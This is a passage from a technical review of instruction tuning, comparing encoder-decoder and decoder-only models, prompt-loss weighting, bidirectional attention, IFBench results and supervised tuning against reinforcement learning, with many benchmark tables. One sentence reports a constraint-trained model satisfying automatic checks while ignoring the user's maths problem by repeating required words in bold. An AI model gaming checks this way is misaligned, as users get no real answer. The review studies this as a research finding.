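Longpre and colleagues removed other parts of their recipe in the same way. Removing reversed tasks, such as writing the question for a given answer, lowered zero-shot MMLU from 50.3 to 41.7 and BBH from 26.2 to 18.4, but did not change scores on tasks in the training data. This is one of the largest effects in the study, but there is no comparable result for a large decoder. FLAN's team used reversed templates at 137 billion parameters but did not test them separately, and OPT-IML's team excluded them.

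Balancing the sources of data raised zero-shot MMLU scores by 5 points. Both projects found the FLAN and T0 collections the most useful and saw limited gains from more Super-NaturalInstructions data. Training on written-out reasoning also helped both models. Leaving it out lowered the T5's BBH score with reasoning prompts from 33.9 to 18.2, and adding a little of it raised OPT's score on held-out reasoning tasks by 20 points.

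### Training on the instruction as well as the answer

Unlike encoder-decoder models, decoder-only models can be trained with the loss computed on the instruction as well as the answer. This matters most when answers are short. With a 90-token prompt and a 10-token answer, the usual loss, which covers only the answer, uses a tenth of the model's predictions. Weighting all tokens equally uses all the predictions, but nine tenths of them are of prompt tokens.

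Chatterjee and colleagues describe two earlier attempts that are consistent with this. Shi and colleagues found that weighting prompt and answer tokens equally in the training loss helped only when long prompts came with brief answers or when there were few training examples. Huerta-Enochian and Ko found that a small prompt weight was useful for data with short answers and unnecessary for data with long ones. If these findings hold, including the prompt in the loss should suit academic collections like Flan V2 better than chat data.

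In their own experiments, equal weights gave the best average in only one of the 15 pairings of model and dataset. Across 75 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, the best setting gave the prompt some weight in 43. This is weaker support for weighting the prompt than the count suggests, because only 5 of the 35 settings gave the prompt no weight, yet they were best in the other 32 combinations, three times as many as chance would predict. In those five settings, the answer weight only multiplies the usual loss by a constant, so any gain must come from the size of the training steps or from luck.

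The gains persisted in the largest models. For Llama-3-8B, the best weights improved the average by 11 to 16 per cent on all three datasets. Mistral-7B, trained at a quarter of the learning rate, gained 20 per cent on one dataset and less than 2 per cent on the others, so the learning rate may partly explain the difference. In many cases, models trained with loss on the prompts alone still followed instructions better than their base models.

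Above 8 billion parameters, the nearest evidence is the version of OPT-IML trained with loss on the examples. In 5-shot tests at 30 billion parameters, training with examples had lowered scores by 4.4 points at the lower proportion of examples and 2.2 points at the higher. Adding loss on the examples recovered 3.2 and 1.2 of those points, respectively, but still did not beat training without examples.

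### The techniques side by side

Gains and losses are in points unless marked otherwise.

| Technique | Encoder-decoder result | Decoder-only result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing wording-sensitive tasks | T5 770M: +0.7 to 0.8 over random tasks | LLaMA 7B: small preference, gone at 16,000 instructions | Weaker, on an easier kind of test |
| Adding examples to definitions | T5 770M and 3B: +7 to 8 | LLaMA 2 7B: +6 | Reproduced |
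| Judging examples before answering | T5 770M and 3B: +1.6 and +1.0 | LLaMA 2 7B: +2.8 | Reproduced |
| Wrong examples and explanations | T5 3B: no gain, then −1.7 | No separate test | Untested |
| Stripping definitions | T5 770M: almost no loss | LLaMA 7B: −2.6 to −3.1 | Reproduced, at a higher cost |
| Rewriting definitions as short entries | T5 770M and 3B: +4 and +2 | None | Untested |
| Mixing prompts with and without examples | T5 3B: +13.7 on few-shot MMLU | OPT 30B: −1.0 to −4.4 on the 5-shot average | Reversed, probably by formatting |
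| Adding reversed tasks | T5 3B: +8.6 on zero-shot MMLU | Used at 137B without a separate test | Untested |
| Balancing data sources | T5 3B: +4.9 on zero-shot MMLU | OPT 30B: same sources most useful | Reproduced |
| Loss on instruction tokens | No direct counterpart | 1B to 8B: +6.6% with the best weights | Specific to decoder-only models |

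## 2025: both architectures compared from 150 million to 8 billion parameters

The paired experiments on single techniques used T5 and LLaMA models, which were pretrained on different text with different objectives. The 2022 comparison used the same text for both architectures but covered only one size of each. In October 2025, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a comparison at five sizes. At each size, they pretrained an encoder-decoder and a decoder-only model on the same text, then tuned all ten models on the same instructions.

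### Ten models and one tuning recipe

RedLLM is the encoder-decoder family, and DecLLM is the decoder-only family. Each has models with about 150 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. The two families are matched by parameter count, whereas the encoder-decoders of 2022 had more than twice as many parameters as the decoder-only models they were compared with. At 8 billion parameters, DecLLM has 32 layers, and RedLLM has 14 in the encoder and 14 in the decoder. RedLLM uses several features of recent decoder-only models, including their method of encoding token order.

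Every model processed about 1.6 trillion tokens of RedPajama, an open reproduction of LLaMA's training text, in sequences of 2,048 tokens. DecLLM was trained with causal language modelling and RedLLM with prefix language modelling. RedLLM's encoder took the first 1,024 tokens of each sequence and the loss covered only the other 1,024, so RedLLM was trained to predict 0.8 trillion tokens, half as many as DecLLM.

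Zhang, Cheng and colleagues instruction-tuned the models on the Flan Collection, which has more than 1,800 tasks, and computed the loss on answers only. They used a learning rate of 0.001, the same as T0's. Each model trained for 190,000 steps of 1,024 examples, or about 195 million examples in total. That is 13 times the roughly 15 million examples that Longpre and colleagues count in the collection. The team also tuned a second copy of each DecLLM with bidirectional attention over the input, which the model had not used in pretraining.

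The score is an average over 13 benchmarks, mostly in percent correct. The first table gives the zero-shot results.

| Zero-shot average | 150M | 1B | 2B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedLLM, before tuning | 18.11 | 18.82 | 19.38 | 19.39 | 20.04 |
| RedLLM, after tuning | 31.23 | 48.55 | 50.19 | 55.61 | 59.69 |
| RedLLM, tuning gain | 13.1 | 29.7 | 30.8 | 36.2 | 39.7 |
| DecLLM, before tuning | 21.14 | 24.39 | 26.29 | 28.12 | 31.13 |
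| DecLLM, after tuning | 29.97 | 43.70 | 53.84 | 54.63 | 58.26 |
| DecLLM, tuning gain | 8.8 | 19.3 | 27.6 | 26.5 | 27.1 |
| DecLLM, tuned with bidirectional input attention | 33.73 | 50.12 | 56.15 | 58.07 | 63.03 |

### A larger gain from a weaker start

At 8 billion parameters, tuning added 39.7 points to RedLLM and 27.1 to DecLLM, yet the tuned models finished only 1.4 points apart. Write $B$ for a model's score before tuning, $A$ for its score after tuning and $G = A - B$ for the gain. The difference between the two gains then has two parts:

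$$G_{\text{Red}} - G_{\text{Dec}} = (B_{\text{Dec}} - B_{\text{Red}}) + (A_{\text{Red}} - A_{\text{Dec}})$$

At 8 billion parameters, RedLLM's gain exceeded DecLLM's by 12.5, of which 11.1 came from its lower start and 1.4 from its higher finish. The lower start therefore accounts for almost nine tenths of the extra gain. That share is about the same at 4 billion parameters, 71 per cent at 150 million and just over half at 1 billion. At 2 billion, DecLLM finished ahead, so RedLLM gained more only because it had started lower.

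RedLLM's low zero-shot score before tuning is probably a poor measure of what it had learned. That score rose by only two points between the smallest and the largest model, while its predictions of ordinary text improved with size at about the same rate as DecLLM's. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues suspect that DecLLM scored higher before tuning mostly because causal language modelling more closely matches the way the benchmarks are posed.

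Solved examples in the prompt should reduce such a mismatch. The next table gives the few-shot averages, with three to eight examples depending on the benchmark.

| Few-shot average | 150M | 1B | 2B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedLLM, before → after tuning | 26.5 → 31.2 | 27.8 → 47.3 | 30.9 → 51.3 | 30.0 → 56.4 | 35.1 → 61.3 |
| DecLLM, before → after tuning | 26.2 → 30.1 | 32.8 → 41.6 | 35.3 → 51.8 | 38.8 → 57.2 | 43.4 → 59.0 |
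| DecLLM, tuned with bidirectional input attention | 31.5 | 48.1 | 56.5 | 56.0 | 62.5 |

Examples raised the untuned 8-billion-parameter RedLLM's score from 20 to 35 and DecLLM's from 31 to 43, so the gap before tuning shrank only from 11 points to 8. Either examples do little to fix RedLLM's trouble with prompts, or the untuned RedLLM was worse at these tasks and tuning closed the gap. The scores after tuning favour the first explanation, since a model that lacked the underlying knowledge would have had to learn it from the tuning data.

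### How far to trust a gap of one or two points

RedLLM scored higher than DecLLM in zero-shot tests at four of the five sizes, and its average over all five was 1.0 point higher. At 2 billion parameters, DecLLM led by 53.84 to 50.19. With solved examples, DecLLM led at 2 and 4 billion, but by less than a point.

The reversal at 2 billion parameters is probably noise. If scores rose smoothly with the logarithm of size, a 2-billion-parameter model would score halfway between the 1-billion and 4-billion models. RedLLM would then score 52.1, almost two points above its actual score, and DecLLM would score 49.2, nearly five points below its actual score, giving RedLLM a three-point lead. Irregularities this large match or exceed most of the gaps between the architectures, so it is fair to call the two families tied at equal size. The gap between them has no steady trend in either direction from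 150 million to 8 billion parameters.

This tie contradicts the simplest reading of the 2022 results, that encoder-decoder models are better suited to instruction tuning. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that small decoder-only models cannot benefit from instruction tuning. Tuning roughly doubled DecLLM's score at 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the range in which FLAN's models had got worse on held-out tasks.

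### The same scores at half the computation

DecLLM needs about twice as much computation as an encoder-decoder RedLLM of the same size, so if the two perform equally well at the same size, RedLLM performs better for the same amount of computation. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also measured speed on two of Google's TPU chips and found that RedLLM processed more examples per second in both training and use, with an advantage that grew with model size.

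Judging by pretraining alone, DecLLM looked like the better choice. It had lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, than RedLLM at equal size, though the two were nearly level at equal computation. When model size and training length were optimized for each computation budget, DecLLM did better at most budgets, especially large ones, and RedLLM had a slight edge only at small ones.

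The 8-billion-parameter RedLLM and the 4-billion-parameter DecLLM have similar perplexity and need similar compute to run. Before instruction tuning, DecLLM led by 28.1 to 20.0 without solved examples and by 38.8 to 35.1 with them. After tuning, RedLLM led in both kinds of test.

The next table pairs each RedLLM with a DecLLM of half its size, so that both take roughly the same compute to run. Each cell gives the zero-shot and few-shot averages after tuning.

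| RedLLM / DecLLM | RedLLM | DecLLM | DecLLM, bidirectional input attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B / 1B | 50.2, 51.3 | 43.7, 41.6 | 50.1, 48.1 |
| 4B / 2B | 55.6, 56.4 | 53.8, 51.8 | 56.2, 56.5 |
| 8B / 4B | 59.7, 61.3 | 54.6, 57.2 | 58.1, 56.0 |

RedLLM beats the ordinary DecLLM in every pair, by 2 to 10 points. Giving DecLLM bidirectional attention over the input removes most of that lead. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues conclude that RedLLM still offers the best trade-off between quality and computation, but the zero-shot scores are practically equal in two of the three pairs. RedLLM leads in both kinds of test only in the largest pair.

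### Most of the tests are in the tuning data

The 13 benchmarks measure cross-task generalisation only if the Flan Collection leaves them out, and it leaves out very few. Longpre and colleagues list four of the benchmarks as "held-in", meaning that the collection contains their training examples. The collection also includes all 62 datasets from the original FLAN, and Wei and colleagues list HellaSwag and TriviaQA among those. It also includes all 46 tasks of UnifiedQA, a set of question-answering datasets.

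| Benchmarks | Related tuning data in the Flan Collection | Level of test |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, RTE, ARC, ANLI | The same datasets | New examples of trained tasks |
| HellaSwag, TriviaQA | The same datasets | New examples of trained tasks |
| UnifiedQA | The same datasets | New examples of trained tasks |
| WMT (translation between English and German or Chinese) | Other translation data, including German | Seen category |
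| GSM8K, StrategyQA, CommonsenseQA | Maths word problems and commonsense reasoning | Seen category at best |
| MMLU, BBH | Neither benchmark | Held-out tasks |

The reasoning benchmarks in the fifth row are not strictly held out. *Orca* (2023), which reuses the collection, describes 18 tasks with written-out reasoning, covering maths word problems, commonsense reasoning and science questions. When Longpre and colleagues removed the written-out reasoning data from an evenly weighted mixture, the 3-billion-parameter T5 fell from 41.4 to 29.1 on a group of five reasoning benchmarks that includes all three in the table, while its MMLU score fell by only half a point.

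That leaves MMLU and BBH. Even MMLU is not a new category, because the collection contains other multiple-choice exams, such as the science questions in ARC. If the 13 benchmarks count equally, the two held-out ones make up 15 per cent of the average. A five-point lead on both would move the average by

$$\frac{2 \times 5}{13} \approx 0.8$$

points, which would vanish in the irregularities between sizes.

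Scores on trained and held-out tasks can also move in opposite directions. Longpre and colleagues tuned five sizes of T5 on 8 to 1,873 tasks. Scores on trained tasks peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, though less in larger models. Scores on MMLU, which was held out, kept rising roughly log-linearly with the number of tasks, and only the smallest T5 peaked before the full set. An average made up mostly of trained tasks could therefore hide a real difference in generalisation or show one that does not exist.

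The results on individual benchmarks are also inconclusive. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues report two clear differences, with RedLLM doing much better on ANLI and DecLLM doing better on ARC. Both datasets are in the tuning data. RedLLM's lead on ANLI is consistent with the idea that bidirectional attention helps a model compare two pieces of text, but it shows only that RedLLM learned a task it was trained on better than DecLLM did.

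The overlap also weakens the argument that RedLLM's abilities were present before tuning. RedLLM could easily have learned the tasks during tuning, since many of the 195 million examples came from the tested datasets. The study is strong evidence that one tuning recipe works on both architectures up to 8 billion parameters, but it provides little evidence about which architecture generalises better to unseen tasks.

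### Why bidirectional attention helped this time

Allowing bidirectional attention over the input only during instruction tuning raised DecLLM's zero-shot average by 2.3 to 6.4 points, with gains at every size. In 2022, Wang and colleagues made the same change to a causal decoder-only model and found no gain on T0's held-out datasets and a one-point gain on their other evaluation suite. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues cite the 2022 study in support of bidirectional attention, but the large benefits in that study came from models that had used it during pretraining.

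The amount of tuning is one possible reason for the conflict. A causal model has to learn to use connections between tokens that its mask had always blocked. Wang and colleagues tuned on 13 billion tokens. DecLLM's 195 million examples would exceed that if they averaged 67 tokens, and many Flan prompts are much longer.

A long adaptation is not always necessary, however. Kopiczko and colleagues saw gains of 1.5 and 2.2 points from the mask alone after tuning on about 10,000 examples. Their full method, Bitune, goes further and processes the prompt twice, once with a causal mask and once with an open one. Each pass has its own small set of added parameters. In every layer, the model then mixes the two sets of keys and values, the vectors through which later tokens draw on the prompt:

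$$K = (1-\alpha)\,K_{\text{causal}} + \alpha\,K_{\text{bidirectional}}$$

and likewise for the values, where training sets the proportion $\alpha$ separately for each layer. The model generates its answer in the usual causal way from the mixture. The price is a second pass over the prompt.

The table shows zero-shot averages on five multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and ARC. The comparison is with ordinary LoRA tuning.

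| Model | Untuned | LoRA | Bitune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 40.4 | 45.7 | 49.7 |
| Phi-2, 2.7B | 61.9 | 63.9 | 64.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.2 | 52.6 | 54.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 67.4 | 71.8 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2 | 70.4 | 72.7 |

Bitune beat LoRA on all five models, though by only 0.1 points on Gemma 7B. The extra parameters explain little of the gain, since doubling LoRA's parameters changed the averages by at most half a point. The second pass contributes something by itself, because using two causal passes gained 1.2 points over LoRA on Gemma 2B and 0.7 on Llama 3 8B, compared with 4.0 and 2.3 for the full method. Model size does not predict the benefit well, since Llama 3 8B gained far more than the slightly smaller Gemma 7B.

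Kopiczko and colleagues also trained each model on individual tasks. On GSM8K, where the model has to write out its solution, Bitune beat LoRA on all five models by 0.3 to 3.0 points. The benefit therefore extends to generating answers as well as ranking given ones.

The positive and negative results differ more clearly in their choice of tests than in their amount of tuning. Opening the mask during tuning did not help on the held-out categories of T0's suite or in the BLOOM experiments by Sutawika and colleagues, which also held out whole categories. It helped on Wang and colleagues' broader suite, on the five benchmarks used for Bitune and on DecLLM's average score, none of which holds out whole categories. Bidirectional attention may therefore help a causal model read familiar kinds of question without improving its transfer to new kinds of task. Comparing DecLLM's MMLU and BBH scores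 separately, with and without the open mask, would be a first check.

### Turning Gemma into an encoder-decoder

Earlier in 2025, an overlapping Google team, Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues, had built modern encoder-decoders with less compute by converting Gemma 2, Google's open decoder-only family, instead of pretraining from scratch. Google released models made this way as T5Gemma.

The conversion uses one copy of Gemma's layers as the encoder, with the causal mask removed, and another as the decoder. The decoder also needs cross-attention, which Gemma lacks, so the team initialized those layers with Gemma's self-attention weights. They then continued pretraining on up to 2 trillion tokens, mostly by prefix language modelling with distillation, in which a model learns to match another model's predicted probabilities. The converted models matched the originals' performance after only tens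 of billions of tokens.

2B-2B, converted from a 2-billion-parameter model, has about 4 billion parameters but takes about as much compute to run as the original, so the comparison is compute-matched, like the one in 2022. The team also pretrained and converted four smaller models. The averages before and after tuning cover different benchmarks, so the table can be used to compare architectures but not to measure gains from tuning.

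| Size of the decoder-only original | Before tuning: original / converted | After tuning: original / converted |
|---|---|---|
| 15M | 23.4 / 22.8 | 6.2 / 9.8 |
| 57M | 26.7 / 26.9 | 9.8 / 12.9 |
| 205M | 32.3 / 31.6 | 12.9 / 17.5 |
| 780M | 39.7 / 39.5 | 23.5 / 30.7 |
| 2B | 47.9 / 49.7 | 39.0 / 46.1 |
| 9B | 61.7 / 63.1 | 59.6 / 64.5 |

The two designs are within two points of each other at every size before tuning, but the encoder-decoder leads by 3 to 7 points afterward. The last two rows include reinforcement learning from human feedback after instruction tuning. Among models of the same size, base scores did not reliably predict tuned scores. The rank correlation between base and tuned scores was 0.97 across all the team's variants, but within a single size it averaged 0.42 and was not statistically significant.

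The gains from tuning can be estimated on four benchmarks, which are reported with the same number of solved examples before and after tuning. MBPP, like HumanEval, tests the ability to write short Python programs.

| Test | Gemma 2 2B | 2B-2B | Gemma 2 9B | 9B-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.9 → 49.8 | 46.8 → 61.5 | 71.1 → 71.8 | 71.3 → 76.7 |
| BBH | 40.2 → 44.8 | 51.9 → 57.5 | 68.9 → 72.0 | 74.7 → 76.4 |
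| MBPP | 30.4 → 37.8 | 37.4 → 44.0 | 52.0 → 59.2 | 55.6 → 64.8 |
| HumanEval | 19.5 → 43.3 | 27.4 → 47.6 | 39.0 → 65.9 | 40.2 → 72.0 |

At 9 billion parameters, the encoder-decoder started 2.7 points ahead on average and still gained 2.5 points more from tuning, so a weak start does not explain its larger gain here. On MMLU the two started level, and tuning added 5.4 points to the encoder-decoder and 0.7 to the original decoder-only model. Architecture may not be the only cause, because the team adjusted the tuning learning rate for the encoder-decoders and kept Gemma's recipe for the rest. Gemma's tuning data are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how far these tests are held out.

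The converted models had also received more pretraining. To test whether this explained their higher scores, Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B on another 6 trillion tokens. Its score before instruction tuning rose from 47.9 to 48.6, still below the converted model's 49.7. They don't report its score after instruction tuning, where the gap between the two designs is much larger.

To isolate the effect of the attention mask, the team also built a 2B-2B model whose encoder kept the causal mask. After instruction tuning, it scored 41.7, compared with 46.4 for the normal version and 39.0 for the original Gemma. The bidirectional mask thus accounts for 4.7 of the 7.4 points between the original and the converted model. The other 2.7 come from the remaining differences, including the extra parameters and pretraining.

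In the 2022 study, too, the open mask explained about half of the encoder-decoder's lead on T0's suite. The study left open whether the rest came from having a separate encoder or from having twice the parameters. RedLLM has a separate encoder but no extra parameters, and it scored lower in zero-shot tests than DecLLM with an open mask at all five sizes. Encoder-decoders have shown an advantage beyond the mask only when they were about twice as large, so a separate encoder seems to be useful mainly as a way to add parameters without adding computation.

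The conversion can also combine an encoder and a decoder of different sizes. A 9-billion-parameter encoder with a 2-billion-parameter decoder answered GSM8K questions about as quickly as Gemma 2 2B and averaged 50.6 after tuning, compared with 39.0 for Gemma 2 2B. In translation, however, the original Gemma 2 2B scored 65.2 and 2B-2B scored 59.9.

### Prefix pretraining no longer fails

RedLLM's success conflicts with another result from 2022, in which an encoder-decoder pretrained by prefix language modelling had the study's lowest scores after tuning. RedLLM used the same pretraining objective and matched DecLLM without being larger.

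Prefix pretraining can work without conversion or distillation, as it did for RedLLM, which used neither. Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues also pretrained encoder-decoders from scratch on 8 trillion tokens with the prefix objective. After tuning, these models beat the decoder-only originals at all five sizes tested. At 2B-2B, the model trained from scratch scored 43.9, compared with 39.0 for Gemma and 46.4 for the converted model.

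Longer pretraining is a plausible reason. The 2022 model computed its loss on about 84 billion tokens and RedLLM on 800 billion, and a decoder may need many more tokens to learn to use its encoder well. RedLLM's decoder did come to rely on its encoder. When the encoder received only one token, perplexity on short texts got much worse, though less so in the larger models. Wang and colleagues did not run this test on the 2022 model, so there is no evidence that its decoder ignored the encoder.

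The tests also differ, and most of RedLLM's benchmarks were in its tuning data. Tuning on the tested datasets could raise the scores of a model that would still do badly on new categories. In the Gemma experiments, the ranking of objectives depended on the test. The team tried prefix language modelling and UL2, a mixture of objectives in which the model restores missing text. After instruction tuning, the prefix versions scored higher on the general benchmarks at five of seven sizes, by up to 4 points. When the team fine-tuned the same models on SuperGLUE, the UL2 versions scored higher at six of seven.

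SuperGLUE includes RTE, CB, COPA and two other datasets from T0's suite, on which span corruption did well in 2022. The general benchmarks involve more writing, such as solving maths problems and programming. Distillation may have favoured the prefix versions, because the team could not apply it to UL2. Even so, the pattern suggests that the old and new results conflict less than their averages do. Restoring missing text seems to prepare an encoder-decoder better for comparing and classifying short texts, while prefix language modelling seems to prepare it better for generating answers. Tuning RedLLM on T0's training mixture and testing it on T0's held-out datasets would show whether the weakness seen in 2022 has gone.

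## 2025 and 2026: generalisation to unseen tasks in the largest models

The controlled comparisons of the two architectures stop at 9 billion parameters. Frontier models are far larger, and they plainly do well on unseen tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and was more efficient than the human baseline on 96 per cent of the levels. This score does not isolate the effect of instruction tuning, because such models have also gone through long pretraining and reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and a program or another model rewards the good ones. It is very hard to test how much of their ability comes from instruction tuning.

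### Why the 2021 test no longer works

Wei and colleagues could isolate the effect of tuning on FLAN because they chose the tuning tasks, started from a base model with no labelled tasks in its pretraining, and tested the model straight after tuning. Frontier models meet none of these conditions. Their developers seldom publish the training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether a model was trained on the task category they test.

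Publishing the training data solves only part of the problem. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters, released with its base version, training recipe and data. Its 20 trillion tokens of pretraining text include material in the style of instruction tuning. NVIDIA also generated questions and answers modelled on the training sets of many public datasets, covering commonsense, logic, maths and reading comprehension. Another part consists of confidentiality agreements followed by hypotheses about them and the correct answers, which is a form of natural language inference, a category that both T0 and FLAN held out. The base model has therefore already had some instruction tuning, so its score is not a clean baseline for measuring the effect of further tuning.

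The supervised stage, which corresponds to instruction tuning, also uses other models' output. NVIDIA used answers and records of actions from GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and several others, so its model could have learned skills in a held-out category from a teacher model. Microsoft AI (2026) trained MAI-Thinking-1, a trillion-parameter model, without distillation from other companies' models, but the *MAI-Thinking-1* model card lists "model-generated completions" as the data for supervised tuning.

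Several more stages follow. NVIDIA gave Nemotron 3 Ultra reinforcement learning on a wide mix of tasks, then trained it to match more than ten specialised versions of itself. On IFBench, a test of precise instruction following, it scored 62.3 after supervised tuning, 78.4 after reinforcement learning and 81.7 at the end. If $B$ is the base model's score, the total gain is

$$81.7 - B = (62.3 - B) + 16.1 + 3.3$$

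and only the first term on the right is the tuning gain. NVIDIA's results for the base model do not include IFBench, so $B$ is unknown. Knowing it would still not settle the matter, because the stages depend on one another. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) notes that high scores after supervised tuning may be a poor guide to what reinforcement learning then adds. ("SFT", supervised fine-tuning, is the usual name for the supervised stage, and "RL" stands for reinforcement learning.)

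### What an adequate test would hold out

An adequate test would remove a whole category of task, such as inference, from every stage of training: the question-and-answer sets in pretraining, the supervised data, the reinforcement learning tasks, and the training of any model that writes or grades answers. Developers can't remove every trace of inference from ordinary web text, but they can leave out the datasets built to teach it.

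The developer would then train two versions, one with instruction tuning and one without, and give both the same reinforcement learning. The version without instruction tuning would need prompts suited to it. Repeating the comparison at several model sizes, with a different category held out each time, would show whether cross-task generalisation persists as models grow.

The cost explains why this is unlikely to happen soon. FLAN needed a new tuning run for each held-out category, but the same test now needs a new pretraining run. Nemotron 3 Ultra uses 55 billion of its parameters for each token, so by the usual estimate one pretraining run and one FLAN tuning run take

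$$6 \times (55\times10^{9}) \times (20\times10^{12}) = 6.6\times10^{24} \quad\text{and}\quad 6 \times (137\times10^{9}) \times (0.246\times10^{9}) \approx 2.0\times10^{20}$$

operations, a ratio of about 33,000.

A design that needs less compute would change only the end of pretraining. NVIDIA did something similar to test its generated questions, training an existing base model on another 100 billion tokens with and without them. The questions raised the score on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9, and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 64.8 to 66.6. Average maths scores barely changed. Because NVIDIA modelled the questions on existing benchmarks, this mostly tests familiar kinds of task. Leaving one category out of the generated questions would make the test stricter, although the earlier pretraining data would still contain some instruction-style text.

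### From IFEval to IFBench

Tests of new constraints need even fewer resources. IFEval, one of the benchmarks that Tülu 3 targeted, has 25 types of constraint that a program can check. Developers generated training data from these types, and models with as few as 2 billion parameters soon scored above 80 per cent. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench to test whether models can also follow constraints they were not trained on. IFBench adds 58 new types of constraint, such as using two statements for every question, to 300 unpublished user requests. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two of the leading models at the time, scored below 50 per cent.

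Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval. The gap between the two benchmarks probably overstates the overfitting, because they also chose the new constraints to be difficult. Their training experiments are better evidence. They took an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model and trained it with reinforcement learning, using the checking programs to compute the reward. They trained on IFEval's constraints and 29 new ones, none of which appear in IFBench. The score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench, so training carried over to new constraints, though the model still failed to meet more than half of them.

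Transfer between kinds of constraint was uneven. When Pyatkin and colleagues left out all training constraints on length, or all those on keywords, IFEval scores dropped clearly, but leaving out constraints on capital letters or on format made almost no difference. They also varied the numeric ranges in the constraints. For instance, a model trained only on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than a model trained on limits of 1 to 20. Training on a wider range that included the tested one worked as well as training on the tested range alone, and often better.

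The training lowered the model's AlpacaEval score from 33.5 to 21.3, and some outputs satisfied the constraints while ignoring the request. Given a maths problem about a flower shop and a list of words to include, one model printed the required words in bold over and over.

By late 2026 the leading scores on IFBench were above 80 per cent.

| Model | IFBench |
|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, after preference training | 25.5 |
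| The same model after reinforcement learning on constraints | 44.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, after supervised tuning only | 62.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 72.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, final | 81.7 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 82.9 |
| Grok 4.20 (reasoning) | 82.9 |
| Grok 4.3 (medium) | 83.3 |

The last three scores come from Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, an independent ranking. The smaller Nemotron's score comes from *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). Scoring rules vary between sources, so differences of a point or two mean little.

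The rise since 2025 is too large to be an effect of scoring, but not all of it is generalisation from IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues published 29 training constraints with the benchmark, designed to teach skills that models lacked, such as counting and copying. Developers have since used them. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, reports reinforcement learning on prompts with constraints from both IFEval and this new training set. For a model trained that way, IFBench tests new tasks from familiar categories, the middle level of held-out testing, so it no longer shows how well the model handles constraints unlike any it has practised.

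### Supervised tuning against reinforcement learning

Most large models now go through reinforcement learning after supervised tuning, so it matters which of the two generalises better. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared them on two tasks whose rules could change, using an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that reads text and images. In a card game, the model had to make 24 from the numbers on four cards. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "northeast" and then had to use "left" and "right" instead. The prompt always stated the current rule.

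The table gives the success rate in the card game and the share of correct steps in navigation, both under the changed rule.

| Task | Before | After supervised tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Supervised tuning made the model worse on all four tests, and reinforcement learning made it better. After supervised tuning, the model lost nearly all of its performance in navigation, which suggests that it kept naming compass points after the prompt had ruled them out. However, reinforcement learning needed a first round of supervised tuning, which Chu and colleagues used to give the model's answers a stable form.

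These results are consistent with the findings on instruction tuning, because the supervised training here used a single rule. If every training prompt states the same rule, a model can ignore the statement and still fit the training data. Instruction tuning avoids this by mixing many tasks. FLAN's gains on held-out categories came from supervised training alone.

Several replies attribute supervised tuning's poor generalisation to the training conditions. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that ordinary supervised tuning could match or beat reinforcement learning when the data were appropriate. According to *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), the original comparison left long written-out reasoning out of the training answers, and many similar studies measure whether a model keeps old skills instead of whether it gains new ones. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes,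 SFT Memorizes"* (November 2026) reached much the same conclusion and added that supervised tuning also needs enough data. A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), lists varied prompts combined with written-out reasoning as one setting where supervised tuning has outperformed reinforcement learning. This combination is close to the original recipe for instruction tuning.

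Reinforcement learning seems less likely than supervised fine-tuning to damage what a model already knows. It trains on answers the model itself produced, which keeps the model nearer to its starting point, and *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* cites work that found less forgetting for this reason. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) instead looks to the data for the cause of reinforcement learning's better generalisation, and proposes filtering the supervised examples to close that gap in models that handle images.

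Pyatkin and colleagues provide a useful check on the slogan, although they compared reinforcement learning with preference training, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. With the same prompts and checking programs, reinforcement learning scored 9 to 10 points higher on IFEval, whose constraints were in the training data, but only 1 to 3 points higher on IFBench, whose constraints were new.

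They also tried reinforcement learning on base models, without supervised tuning. Each cell gives two final scores, one for training that started from the base model and one for training that started from an already tuned version.

| Model family | IFEval: from base / from tuned | IFBench: from base / from tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.2 / 92.2 | 54.1 / 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.8 / 89.1 | 53.7 / 45.9 |
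| OLMo 2 | 70.4 / 74.5 | 46.6 / 44.6 |

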